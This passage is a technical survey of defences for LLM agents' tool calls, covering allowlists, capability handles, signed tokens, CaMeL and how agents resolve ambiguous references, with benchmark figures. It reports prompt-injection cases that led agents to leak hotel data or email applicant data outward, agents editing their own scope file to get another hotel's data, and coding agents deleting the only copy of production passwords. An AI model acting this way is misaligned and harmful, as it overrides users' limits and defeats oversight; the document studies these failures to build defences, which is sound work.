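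None of the 48 prepared bypass attempts succeeded. They included invisible characters, lookalike letters, values of the wrong type and strange amounts. The test suite had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which rejected an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", passed because any such comparison with it is false. The current version requires the amount to be within the range.

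Mellafe Zuvic then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, telling the model the reason for each denial. GLM-5.2 made 29 unauthorized attempts, all of which failed. Nine other calls were malformed, and two were harmless and went through. ScopeGate also allowed all ten harmless calls in a separate test.

These results show that the code compares values reliably, at least against these attacks. They are much weaker evidence about whether a business could use it. The same person wrote the control and designed the tests, which used mock payments. Even if the ten harmless calls were a random sample of a shop's work, they would be too few to rule out ScopeGate wrongly refusing about a quarter of legitimate calls. A shop that pays new suppliers every week would also need someone to keep the list up to date.

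### Permitted values that the task didn't need

ScopeGate compares each restricted argument with a fixed list. If Dana is on the list of people who may receive the budget folder, ScopeGate allows a call that shares it with her, whether Alice or a stranger's email prompted the call. Checking whether a value is permitted in general is easier than checking whether the current request calls for it.

Baig and colleagues tested the easier check in a hotel-management system. A tool for fetching reservations took a `hotel_id` argument, and the server correctly checked that the user had access to that hotel. The user had access to three hotels but was working on one. In each of 41 trials, a message in the user's turn asked for another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison. The models requested the figures in 26 trials, and the server supplied them every time. The other 15 trials used three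 versions of GPT-5.6, which always declined.

Baig and colleagues count all 26 as leaks, which is debatable because a user with access to three hotels may well want to compare them. Their trials with instructions hidden in a guest's note are better evidence, because in those a stranger specified the hotel. The server released another hotel's data in 9 of 66 such trials, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The server's access check was correct each time, because the user did have access to that hotel.

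Some services don't make even the easier check of whether the user has access to the requested record. Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. The traditional example is a web page that shows somebody else's invoice when a visitor changes the number in its address. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes how a public chatbot can pass an identifier chosen by a stranger to such a service. Checking the user's access fixes this flaw, but not the one in the hotel trials.

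### Arguments that tools can't handle safely

Several studies have examined how servers for the Model Context Protocol handle the arguments they receive. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, scanned 39,884 code repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. Each flaw let an argument of the correct type reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or opening a file outside the intended folder. The researchers note that the protocol standardizes the format of a call, while writing safe arguments is "implicitly delegated" to the agent.

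Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Attackers could trigger 40 of the vulnerabilities through a tool call. Under 2% of the 1,856 tool descriptions the researchers examined gave the model any security guidance about the arguments. They also examined 41 fixes by developers and found that 4 left the server exploitable.

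*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) attributed 18 of 24 vulnerabilities to poor input checking. This evidence isn't fully independent of the other team's, because both drew on public vulnerability records up to February 2026.

Most of these flaws involve values that would be dangerous no matter who sent them, such as a file name containing a hidden command. An account number, by contrast, can be safe to process and still belong to the wrong person. The studies show that many servers accept the model's arguments with too little checking, but they don't measure how many servers check whether a particular value is authorized.

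### Path checks in the filesystem server

Anthropic's reference filesystem server for the protocol lets a model read and write files in folders that the user lists beforehand. The model supplies a path, and the server checks whether it leads into one of those folders. Cymulate, a security company, found two flaws in this check in March 2025 and explains them in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

CVE-2025-53110 arose because the server checked whether the requested path, as a string, began with the path of an allowed folder. If Alice had allowed `/home/alice/work`, a path into the sibling folder `/home/alice/work_private` also passed. During testing, Claude listed the contents of such a folder and only later remarked that this might be a security vulnerability.

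CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links. The server checked where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed folders. But the code that caught this error was also used for files that didn't exist yet, so it checked only the folder containing the link. That folder was allowed, so the server approved the path.

OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) both give a severity of 7.3 (high). Anthropic released a patch on July 1, 2025. Miggo, a security company that analysed it, says the patch also closed a race between checking a path and writing to the file.

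The server could have avoided comparing path strings by opening each allowed folder once and looking up every path beneath that handle, as `openat2` allows on Linux. Requiring a slash after the folder's name would have been a simpler fix for the string comparison, but no string comparison can prevent the race. CodeQL's developer guide *Potential file system race condition* therefore recommends using file descriptors instead of names whenever possible.

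That is awkward in Node.js, which the filesystem server runs on. The makers of the OpenClaw agent published a library for confining file operations to one folder, and OpenClaw (2026) explains that the usual path comparison "validates a *string*" but doesn't guarantee which file the program opens. Node.js lacks convenient functions for some of the safer operations, so on Unix-like systems the library runs a Python helper program. This may partly explain why developers keep comparing paths. He and colleagues describe a similar flaw in Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. Until a fix in December 2025, the server didn't properly check that a requested path stayed within the permitted repository.

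### Who can write to the list

A list of allowed values offers no protection if the model can add to it. Suppose the shop's agent can pay only approved suppliers, but it also has a tool called `add_supplier`. An email that can get the model to pay a stranger can probably get it to add the stranger to the list first, and the payment then passes the check. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular, because the same text can corrupt both the call and the policy.

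In one version of the hotel experiment, Baig and colleagues removed the `hotel_id` argument, and the server took the hotel from a record of the session's scope. No tool call could name another hotel, but some of the agents could also run general commands on the machine and change the file that held the record. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent altered the file and obtained the other hotel's data. Eleven of these trials used Gemini 3.1 Pro and one used GPT-5.4 mini, and all 12 began with the ordinary-sounding request for a comparison. Baig and colleagues' working system takes the scope from a signed credential, which an agent can't alter in this way.

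To avoid circularity, Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed throughout a conversation. This applies even to policies that people prepare in advance, so an operator couldn't approve a list of suppliers that a model had drafted.

That requirement seems stricter than necessary if the operator checks each account number against a signed contract, but more reasonable if the operator would only skim the draft, as many developers do with agents' requests. Either way, an agent that finds a new supplier's invoice halfway through a task can't pay it until someone has confirmed the account through a channel the sender doesn't control.

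## Trials of explicit authority for agents

ScopeGate lets a model write any account number and then checks it against a list. Another approach is to give the model a few references that work only for the current task, instead of letting it write account numbers, paths and addresses. Each reference includes the authority to use what it refers to.

### A private table of resources

Suppose Alice wants her agent to send the budget to Dana, the auditor, and to add up the company's salaries for Alice herself. She picks the two files and Dana's address from menus. The runtime, which is the software that carries out the model's tool calls, opens the files and fills in a private table:

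| Label | What the runtime holds | Permitted use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | An open handle to the budget | Read |
| F2 | An open handle to the salary list | Read |
| R1 | Dana's address | Send mail |

The model sees only the labels, with short descriptions, and writes calls like this one:

`send_mail(to=R1, attach=F1, body="Here is the budget.")`

The runtime looks up R1 and F1, checks that the table permits these uses, and sends the file. If an email leads the model to try to send the budget to a stranger, the model can't write a call that does so, because `to` accepts only a label and no label refers to the stranger. A made-up label such as F7 also fails. The labels can be short and easy to guess because, like file descriptors, they mean nothing outside this table.

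This design has both properties between the model and the runtime, because a label carries the right to use what it refers to and the model has to select a label for each access. The runtime still needs broad authority to fill in the table, as the shell does before it starts `cat`.

The model may still attach F2 and send Dana everybody's salary, since both labels are valid. It may also put something harmful in the body of the message, such as a link to a fake login page. The runtime could ban anything read from F2 from outgoing mail, but it would then have to track the data after the model had read it.

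PORTICO is the closest working system to this example. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built it for coding agents, which often keep access to a file long after they have finished with it. A person writes a contract for each task. If the task is to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another, it goes like this:

1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py` and its test.
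2. It asks for access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract lists that file as available on request, so PORTICO issues handles for it.
3. The agent edits the file through those handles, and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO withdraws the handles. If the agent tries to use them again, the call fails.

Only a trusted event, such as a test run that PORTICO itself started, can end a grant, so the model can't end one by stating that it has finished.

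Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles at the same times but never withdrew them. That version allowed all ten attempts to reuse access after the work was done, while PORTICO refused them all. In most of the other tests, the same contract supplied both the rules and the scoring, so the results show that PORTICO enforces a contract but don't show whether the contract was right.

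PORTICO can also accept a path from an older tool and look for a live handle that matches it, which is the same compromise WASI's library makes.

*SecureClaw* (2026) uses handles to keep secrets away from the agent. The agent's software receives only an identifier and some harmless details, while trusted components hold the value. These identifiers can travel between channels, so they have to be hard to guess. With N handles in use and random 128-bit identifiers, one guess succeeds with probability N/2¹²⁸. The proof covers the secrecy of the values, not whether the agent picks the right handle.

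### Tokens and leases for single calls

AgentCap lets the model write ordinary arguments but requires a signed token for each call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give a banking policy as an example. Under it, a payment goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes a call to `send_money` and declares an intent, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine checks the call against rules that a developer wrote. The rules must allow that intent for that tool, and the agent must already hold a token for looking up the balance. The new permission must also not be one that the rules forbid combining with another the agent holds.
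3. The engine checks where the recipient came from and refuses one that appears only in untrusted content, such as an email.
4. If every check passes, the engine signs a token that specifies the agent, session, action, resource and intent. The token allows one call within 30 seconds.
5. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call.

If the policy protected the recipient argument, these checks would stop the email from getting Alice's agent to share the budget folder with Dana on Thursday, because Dana's address came only from the email. But if Alice had typed in the address when asking for a summary of Dana's messages, it would count as trusted even for sharing the folder, because the checks establish only where a value appeared and not what the user wanted done with it.

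AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after each refused call. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. With the default settings, one refused call lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would then need about 79 normal calls before it could make another payment. An attacker who can't redirect a payment might therefore still be able to block payments.

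Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, chat, banking and travel tools. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases that pair a task with an injected attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |

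Without an attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, attack success fell from 23.2% to 8.6% for GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero for GPT-5.4, but task completion under attack fell by 11.9 and 7.6 points. These figures come from one run of each test. Some of the remaining successful attacks only asked the model to say something, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from fields that nobody had marked as untrusted.

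*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, which divides each permission into fields and specifies which of four sources may fill each one. The user's request supplies the goal, the chosen files and the destinations. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, a tool's schema determines how to call it, and the results of earlier calls supply data.

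In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result as an issue in the code repository `org/proj`. A model drafts a lease, a short-lived permission to create one issue there, which must cite the words in the request that name the repository. Ordinary code checks the citation before the call runs. If hidden text in a PDF leads the model to draft a lease for `attacker/repo`, the code rejects it because the user never named that repository. The same check catches errors that don't involve an attack, such as reading a table heading as the repository's name.

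Zheng and colleagues replayed security-sensitive events from four benchmarks. The checker accepted none of the 3,746 events it should have refused, and it passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate actions. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, so keeping the sources separate matters a great deal. However, replaying recorded events doesn't show how often a live agent would finish its work. They also didn't measure delays or attack success in complete runs, or test attackers who adapt to the checker, and left these for later work.

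### Permission records and labelled data

Agent libOS (Zhang, 2026) is a runtime for agents that work across many tasks, write their own tools and start child agents. Zhang wanted a new tool to expand what an agent can request without expanding what it is allowed to do. The runtime keeps records for each agent that Zhang calls capabilities. Each capability specifies a resource and the operations permitted on it, and may have an expiry date or a limit on uses.

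When an agent asks to write to a path, the runtime converts the path to a standard form and looks for a matching record. The request must also fit within a ceiling for the task, if the operator has set one, and within a budget. Some requests need a person's approval too, but approval can't authorize a request that has no matching record.

Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks that produced 119 effects, such as changes to files. None of the effects was unauthorized, and the runtime refused no permitted ones. A plain wrapper around the same tools passed the safety check on only 13 of the tasks. Because the tasks were scripted, they tested the runtime rather than a model's judgement. A language model also completed 12 live runs safely. Zhang gives no AgentDojo results and makes no claim about speed. Zhang also acknowledges that injected text can still lead an agent into a harmful action that its task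 permits.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside content, and writes a Python program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
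3. If the program has to make sense of outside text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks these records against security policies before each tool call. A policy could, for example, forbid emailing private data to someone who may not read it.

A hidden instruction in an email can't add a step to the program, but it may still affect which existing branch runs or change a value that the quarantined model extracts. CaMeL's interpreter can also miss that a value depends on untrusted data when the dependence comes from a branch the program didn't take. Its tracking is therefore somewhat less complete than the tracking that Rajani and colleagues proved sufficient in their small language.

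### Which designs join reference and right

AgentCap, IntentCap, Agent libOS and CaMeL all use the word "capability", but they mostly do not use it to mean a reference that carries its own authority.

| Design | Who writes the rules | No designation without authority | No ambient authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PORTICO | A person, for each task | Yes for handles, no for paths | Yes for handles |
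| AgentCap | A developer, for each application | No | In form only |
| IntentCap | A model drafts each lease, and fixed code checks it against the user's selections | No | Yes |
| Agent libOS | The operator | No | No |
| CaMeL | A model writes the program, and developers write the data policies | No | No |

AgentCap's calls carry a token, but the software requests whichever token the model's call needs. A policy lookup on the agent and the arguments it has written decides whether the call is allowed. In IntentCap, the checker requires a particular lease for each action, but the call still names the repository as text. Agent libOS searches an agent's records for a match, as Codezero's kernel did, so Mason's criticism of Codezero also applies to Agent libOS. CaMeL's capabilities are labels on data and do not grant access to resources.

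Lacking both properties doesn't make CaMeL weak, since it also deals with harmful values, which a table of labels lets through.

### Narrower authority for sub-agents

An agent that splits up a job should be able to give each sub-agent less authority than it has itself. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that a holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued them. The service has a secret key k and starts by computing a code from the token's identifier. The holder can then add restrictions, called caveats:

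```
s0 = HMAC(k, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "folder = budget")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
```

HMAC is easy to compute with the right key but infeasible to reverse. The holder passes on the identifier, the caveats and s2. The service recomputes s2 from k and checks that the request satisfies every caveat. Whoever receives the token can add another caveat in the same way, but removing the last one would require s1, which they don't have.

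An agent with a macaroon for all of Alice's folders could give a sub-agent a restricted copy that only allows reading the budget folder. Even if injected text misled the first agent, it could not pass on more access than it had. The agents' software would have to keep macaroons out of the text the models process, though, because anyone who sees an ordinary macaroon can use it.

AgentCap binds each delegated token to one sub-agent, so another agent can't use a copy. In its tests, the gateway refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. But a sub-agent's token must cover the same action and resource as its parent's. Only the number of calls, the lifetime and the depth of further delegation can be reduced. An agent that may make any bank transfer therefore can't give a sub-agent a token for one payee. In IntentCap and Agent libOS, delegation can narrow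 the resource too.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and attacked it through a database of job applicants. They asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included this instruction in the summary it passed to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that contacted both Julie and the outside address.

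CaMeL had worked correctly inside each agent, but the text lost its "untrusted" label when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached. A token that allowed only Slack messages to Julie would also have stopped the email, even if the notification agent was fully misled.

### Who can write the grant

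The main objection to explicit authority for agents is that it requires knowing what a task needs before the task starts. If a person decides what to grant, the agent may get stuck when it finds something unexpected, and if a model decides, an attacker may mislead the model.

PORTICO issues more authority partway through a task, under a contract whose rules a person wrote earlier. This allowed work that a fixed set of permissions had blocked. But the contract had to list `src/serialization.py` before anyone knew that the agent would ask for it, and Santos-Grueiro found that an error in the contract's rules leads PORTICO to grant authority wrongly.

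AgentCap's trials avoided the problem in a similar way. Its developers froze their AgentDojo policies before running the tests, but wrote those policies from descriptions of the benchmark's own tasks. For InjecAgent, they used the list that matches each task to its correct tool, and a developer with a live product doesn't have such a list.

Other designers let the agent's own model write the rules. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested this in *CapLite* with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. They compared CaMeL with Progent, in which the model writes a policy for tool calls; IPIGuard, in which it writes a graph of planned calls; and DRIFT, in which it writes a planned sequence and a checklist of arguments. They also tested their own design, CapLite, in which the model writes no security rules.

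All the defenses faced the same AgentDojo attacks. Xu and colleagues excluded the 20 pairings in which the attacker's only goal is to get a sentence into the answer, which left 13,935 attacked runs for each defense.

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
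| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

(The tokens in the last column are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not credentials.)

The objection held up well in this test. Rules specifying what to allow let attacks through, and Progent's did so with 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL's program specifies what to run, so its failures mostly left tasks unfinished. With one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program. Larger models didn't write safer rules. In the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest.

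The results may not apply to the strongest models. Xu and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning and limited most replies to 2,048 tokens, which may have lowered CaMeL's results in particular, since it needs the model to write whole programs.

A more promising answer, used by both IntentCap and CapLite, is to let a model propose and have fixed code decide. CapLite's model sees only the user's request when it plans the actions that will change something, and it can't add more such actions later. It may then look things up and choose values from a list of candidates. Code allows an action only if each recipient, amount, object and destination exactly matches something in the request.

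Xu and colleagues tested each part by removing it, using eight of the models. Without the exact match, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they kept the match but let the model add actions after reading outside content, 53 succeeded, because an attacker could misuse values that the user had mentioned for another purpose. Letting the model add actions raised task completion under attack by less than a percentage point.

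They also planted records that matched the user's description of the desired item. This fooled the undefended agents in 49 of 104 trials, Progent in 32 and CaMeL in 2. It never fooled CapLite, which accepts an identifier only if the user stated it.

Because of this strictness, CapLite can't use a recipient whom the user described but didn't name. It has to ask the user, and each such question counted as a failure in the test. These questions caused only 8% to 12% of its failed tasks. More often, the model's initial plan left out a necessary action. CapLite also leaves the text of messages unrestricted, so an attacker may still get something harmful sent to the right person.

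### What explicit authority costs

The checks themselves are fast. AgentCap takes a median of 67 microseconds to issue a token and 80 to verify it, negligible beside a call to a language model. *ToolFence* (2026) explains that CaMeL is slower because it has to write a program, often rewrite it after errors, and call a second model to read outside text. CapLite used fewer tokens than even the undefended agent, so explicit rules don't have to increase an agent's token use.

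A bigger drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, though the drop was smaller with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with a team of agents. It reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before the agent had seen any data, so the agent couldn't add a step if the data showed that one was needed. They ran CaMeL without any security policies, and adding policies would probably have blocked some further actions.

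AgentCap and CaMeL haven't been tested with the same models and attacks, so their results don't show which is better. AgentCap and Progent were both tested with GPT-4o on the same 949 attacks. AgentCap completed 74.9% of tasks under attack, compared with 59.6% for Progent, and let fewer attacks through. People prepared AgentCap's policies for the benchmark, while a model wrote Progent's during each run. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate arguments that the model hadn't anticipated. AgentCap's designers ran the comparison, and they don't say how long their policies took to write.

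AgentDojo also somewhat understates how useful every system is under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the injected text sometimes replaces information the task needs. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack has overwritten the payment details, so no agent could pay it correctly. This affects absolute scores more than comparisons between defenses on the same tasks.

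The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so a defense could score well because it happens to suit them. *AutoDojo* (2026) retested CaMeL and DRIFT with newly generated attacks, which mostly succeeded at rates in the low single digits. Fixed attacks may no longer be a useful test for the strongest models, though. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their version without any defense, so CaMeL could only lower its score. They warn against treating this as immunity, because participants in a large public competition, who adapted their attacks, found ones that worked on every frontier model tested.

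## Experiments on ambiguous references to resources

An agent can act on the wrong resource even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose Alice tells her agent to "delete the old report". The file service can't act on that phrase, so the agent first has to turn it into an identifier:

1. The model works out what kind of thing Alice means and calls a search tool, perhaps for files with "report" in the name.
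2. The tool returns candidates, each with an identifier and details such as a title, owner and date.
3. The model chooses a candidate or asks Alice which one she means.
4. The model copies the identifier into a call such as `delete_file(id=17)`, and the service deletes that file.

"Send it to Sam" needs this twice, once for "it" and once for Sam.

The choice in step 3 often follows a rough rule. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried to send email to people's names instead of their addresses, then wrote itself a guideline. If several contacts match, the agent should prefer an exact name, the same city or the most recent contact, and ask only if the choice is still unclear. That would often find the right Sam, but living in the same city is weak evidence that someone should receive a contract.

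*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. The agent scores each candidate between 0 and 1, and acts only if the best score is above a minimum and beats the second best by a set margin. If the minimum is 0.5 and the margin is 0.2, an agent that scores two people called Sam at 0.6 and 0.55 has to ask.

Four things can go wrong when an agent has to find the resource that a user's phrase describes. The search may find several matches. It may find none, or the model may skip the search and invent an identifier. The matching item may change before the agent acts on it. Or the phrase may leave its scope unclear, as "clean up my test files" does.

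### Several matches

When an agent finds two people called Sam, failing to ask which one the user meant and choosing the wrong one are separate errors. Many benchmarks measure only the first. *Learning to Ask* (2024) introduced NoisyToolBench and reported that models tended to make up missing arguments instead of asking for them. *ToolSandbox* (2024) included scenarios where the researchers withheld a tool the task needed and the agent should have recognized that it couldn't proceed.

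*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is fine to carry out, and the other has a single change, such as a missing detail, that should make the agent stop or ask. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half. Some agents objected only after acting, for example by cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) has 516 tasks in which the agent must ask a question, report that the task is impossible or get approval. The best system completed 48.6% of them.

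These scores don't show how often agents choose the wrong item. Tests that check only the final result have a different weakness, because an agent can pass by guessing correctly. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of "Return the shirt I bought last week" from a user who bought several. It tested nine models on office tasks with incomplete, distracting or conflicting instructions. On the easier tasks, 22.7% of the successes came from agents that had never obtained all the information they needed.

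Babu and Indukuri measured how agents choose between resources when a request is ambiguous. They tested five models on 60 tasks, and the ordinary agents had to act and couldn't ask for clarification. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but they acted on the wrong item in 24% to 26% of runs. Nearly all the agents failed on calendar requests that depended on dates and on requests with no single right answer. They made no errors with similar customer accounts or multiple versions of a document.

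Agents that had to resolve the reference before acting made no wrong-item errors, but they completed only 26% to 32% of tasks, compared with about 74% for ordinary agents. Babu and Indukuri found no unnecessary questions, but they checked for them only on requests with one plausible candidate. Their figures imply that the score-based rule also kept the agent from acting in about 60% of all runs, even though the available information identified the right item.

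*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let agents either ask or act, and scored the two separately. It worded each of 69 operations tasks, such as deleting a branch or restarting a service, in 32 ways. Some versions named the target exactly, while others used a vague phrase like "the old one". In runs where the agent acted, the share that affected a wrong target rose from 9.6% with the clearest references to 75.1% with the vaguest. The second figure is high partly by design, because an agent can only guess when a phrase fits several things equally well.

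Some agents acted almost as often when the target was vague as when it was exact. An agent using DeepSeek-v4 acted in 82.9% of runs with exact targets and 81.3% with the vaguest ones. It asked a question in only 1.7% of all runs, compared with 38% to 45% for agents using Claude Haiku 4.5. The surrounding software also affected how often agents asked. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, possibly because Codex makes asking the user an explicit option.

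Models have much less trouble when the request names its target uniquely. *CLASHarness* (2026) used tasks that specified who should receive a message, and in each reported round, between 10 and 14 of the 14 models messaged the right person.

### What the search tool returns

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested how the search tool affects an agent's choice. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The cancellation can't be undone. They varied whether one or two reservations matched the request and what the search returned. The table gives the share of runs in which agents cancelled the reservation or took the equivalent action in another task. The earlier agents used 36 models or configurations, and the newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

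| What exists and what the search returns | Earlier agents | Newest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One match, returned | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two matches, only the first returned | 79% | 93–100% |
| The same, with the limit mentioned in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two matches, the first returned with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
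| Two matches, both returned | 20% | 0% |

The newest models never acted when the search revealed a second match. When it returned a count of two, they always opened the other record first. Most earlier agents usually didn't open it, but one of them, gpt-oss-120b, increased its rate of doing so from under 10% of runs to over 90% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort.

When the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, even the newest models nearly always acted. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better without asking. If everything the agent can look up is the same whether there is one match or two, it can't tell the cases apart, so it acts equally often in both. A more careful model could ask every time, but it would need a better search tool to ask only when there are two matches.

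What the user said also affected earlier agents. When the search returned a count of two reservations but the user said "There is only one", a group of 18 agents acted in 78% of runs, compared with 65% when the user didn't say this. A false claim about the item itself had the opposite effect. When a user asked to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the record showed one item inside, agents acted in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user didn't mention its contents. The agents seem to have checked claims about the record they had found more readily than claims that no other record existed.

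Neither reservation was the correct one in these tests, so an agent that acted had failed to ask. To measure wrong choices, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Zhao and colleagues then changed the lookup to require the user's street and return an account only if the street matched. With this change, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had with only one matching customer, provided the user knew the street and answered truthfully.

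### Invented identifiers

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a user asking a factory agent about quality problems at the bonding station. The agent searched for `BOND-1`, but the station's identifier was `S4`. The search returned no records, and the agent reported that the station had no problems, although it had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

Chethan then ran an experiment with 72 tool calls, using Qwen3-32B. When the model could write any text as an identifier, it made up 43% of the identifiers. When the tool accepted only identifiers from a list for that factory, the model made up none. The experiment tested only one fairly small model, so the 43% may not apply to newer ones. A list prevents any model from using an invented identifier, but the model can still choose `S3` when the user means `S4`.

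### Matches that go stale

An agent may find the right item, but the item may change before the agent acts on it. This is the same time-of-check to time-of-use race that affects file paths, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines a version of it for agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that agents using a web browser are especially vulnerable, because the model may take several seconds to choose an action while the page keeps changing.

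A service can refuse an agent's action if the item's version number has changed since the agent looked it up. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows why this rule may block safe actions. Suppose an agent finds a validated copy of some data and decides to publish it. A routine update to the audit record and a failed validation both change the version number, but only the failed validation makes it unsafe to publish. If the service instead checked at the moment of writing that the data was still valid, it would allow the action after the audit update and refuse it after the failed validation.

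A handle would ensure the agent acts on the same report, but it wouldn't show that Bob has since added the only copy of this month's figures to that report.

### Unclear scope

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches," listed the branches on a remote server, and tried to delete those matching a pattern. The request was ambiguous, since the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

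In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a similar request for a folder with five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one, `.env.old`, held the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the agents deleted the passwords. In a larger test, the researchers ran the same requests with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the statement raised the share of Claude Code runs with out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%.

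*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 48 tasks and 20,160 runs. When requests left restrictions unclear or unstated, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that followed the restrictions fell by 73 points. Much of that drop reflects what users left out, since an agent can't knowingly follow a rule it never received. The researchers estimate that asking the user clarifying questions wouldn't have prevented most of these violations.

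These tests contain traps, so they don't show how common the problem is in normal use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and identified episodes where the agent's work didn't match what the developer wanted. In 10.2% of those episodes, the agent had done more than the developer asked. Deciding what counts as too much takes judgement. The grading rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), for example, treat "clean it up" as permission to tidy a file the agent has already changed.

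### When to ask

Asking about every small doubt would make an agent tiresome to use. A simple rule is to ask when the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the inconvenience of being asked.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it has found the wrong report, and asking Alice would take a minute of her time. If the agent moves the wrong file to the trash and tells her, restoring it takes five minutes. If the agent permanently deletes it, rewriting the report takes eight hours.

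| Action | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move to the trash | 5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 1 minute | Act |
| Delete permanently | 480 minutes | 48 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |

The agent should ask before moving a file to the trash only if the chance of an error is above 20%. For permanent deletion, the threshold is about 0.2%.

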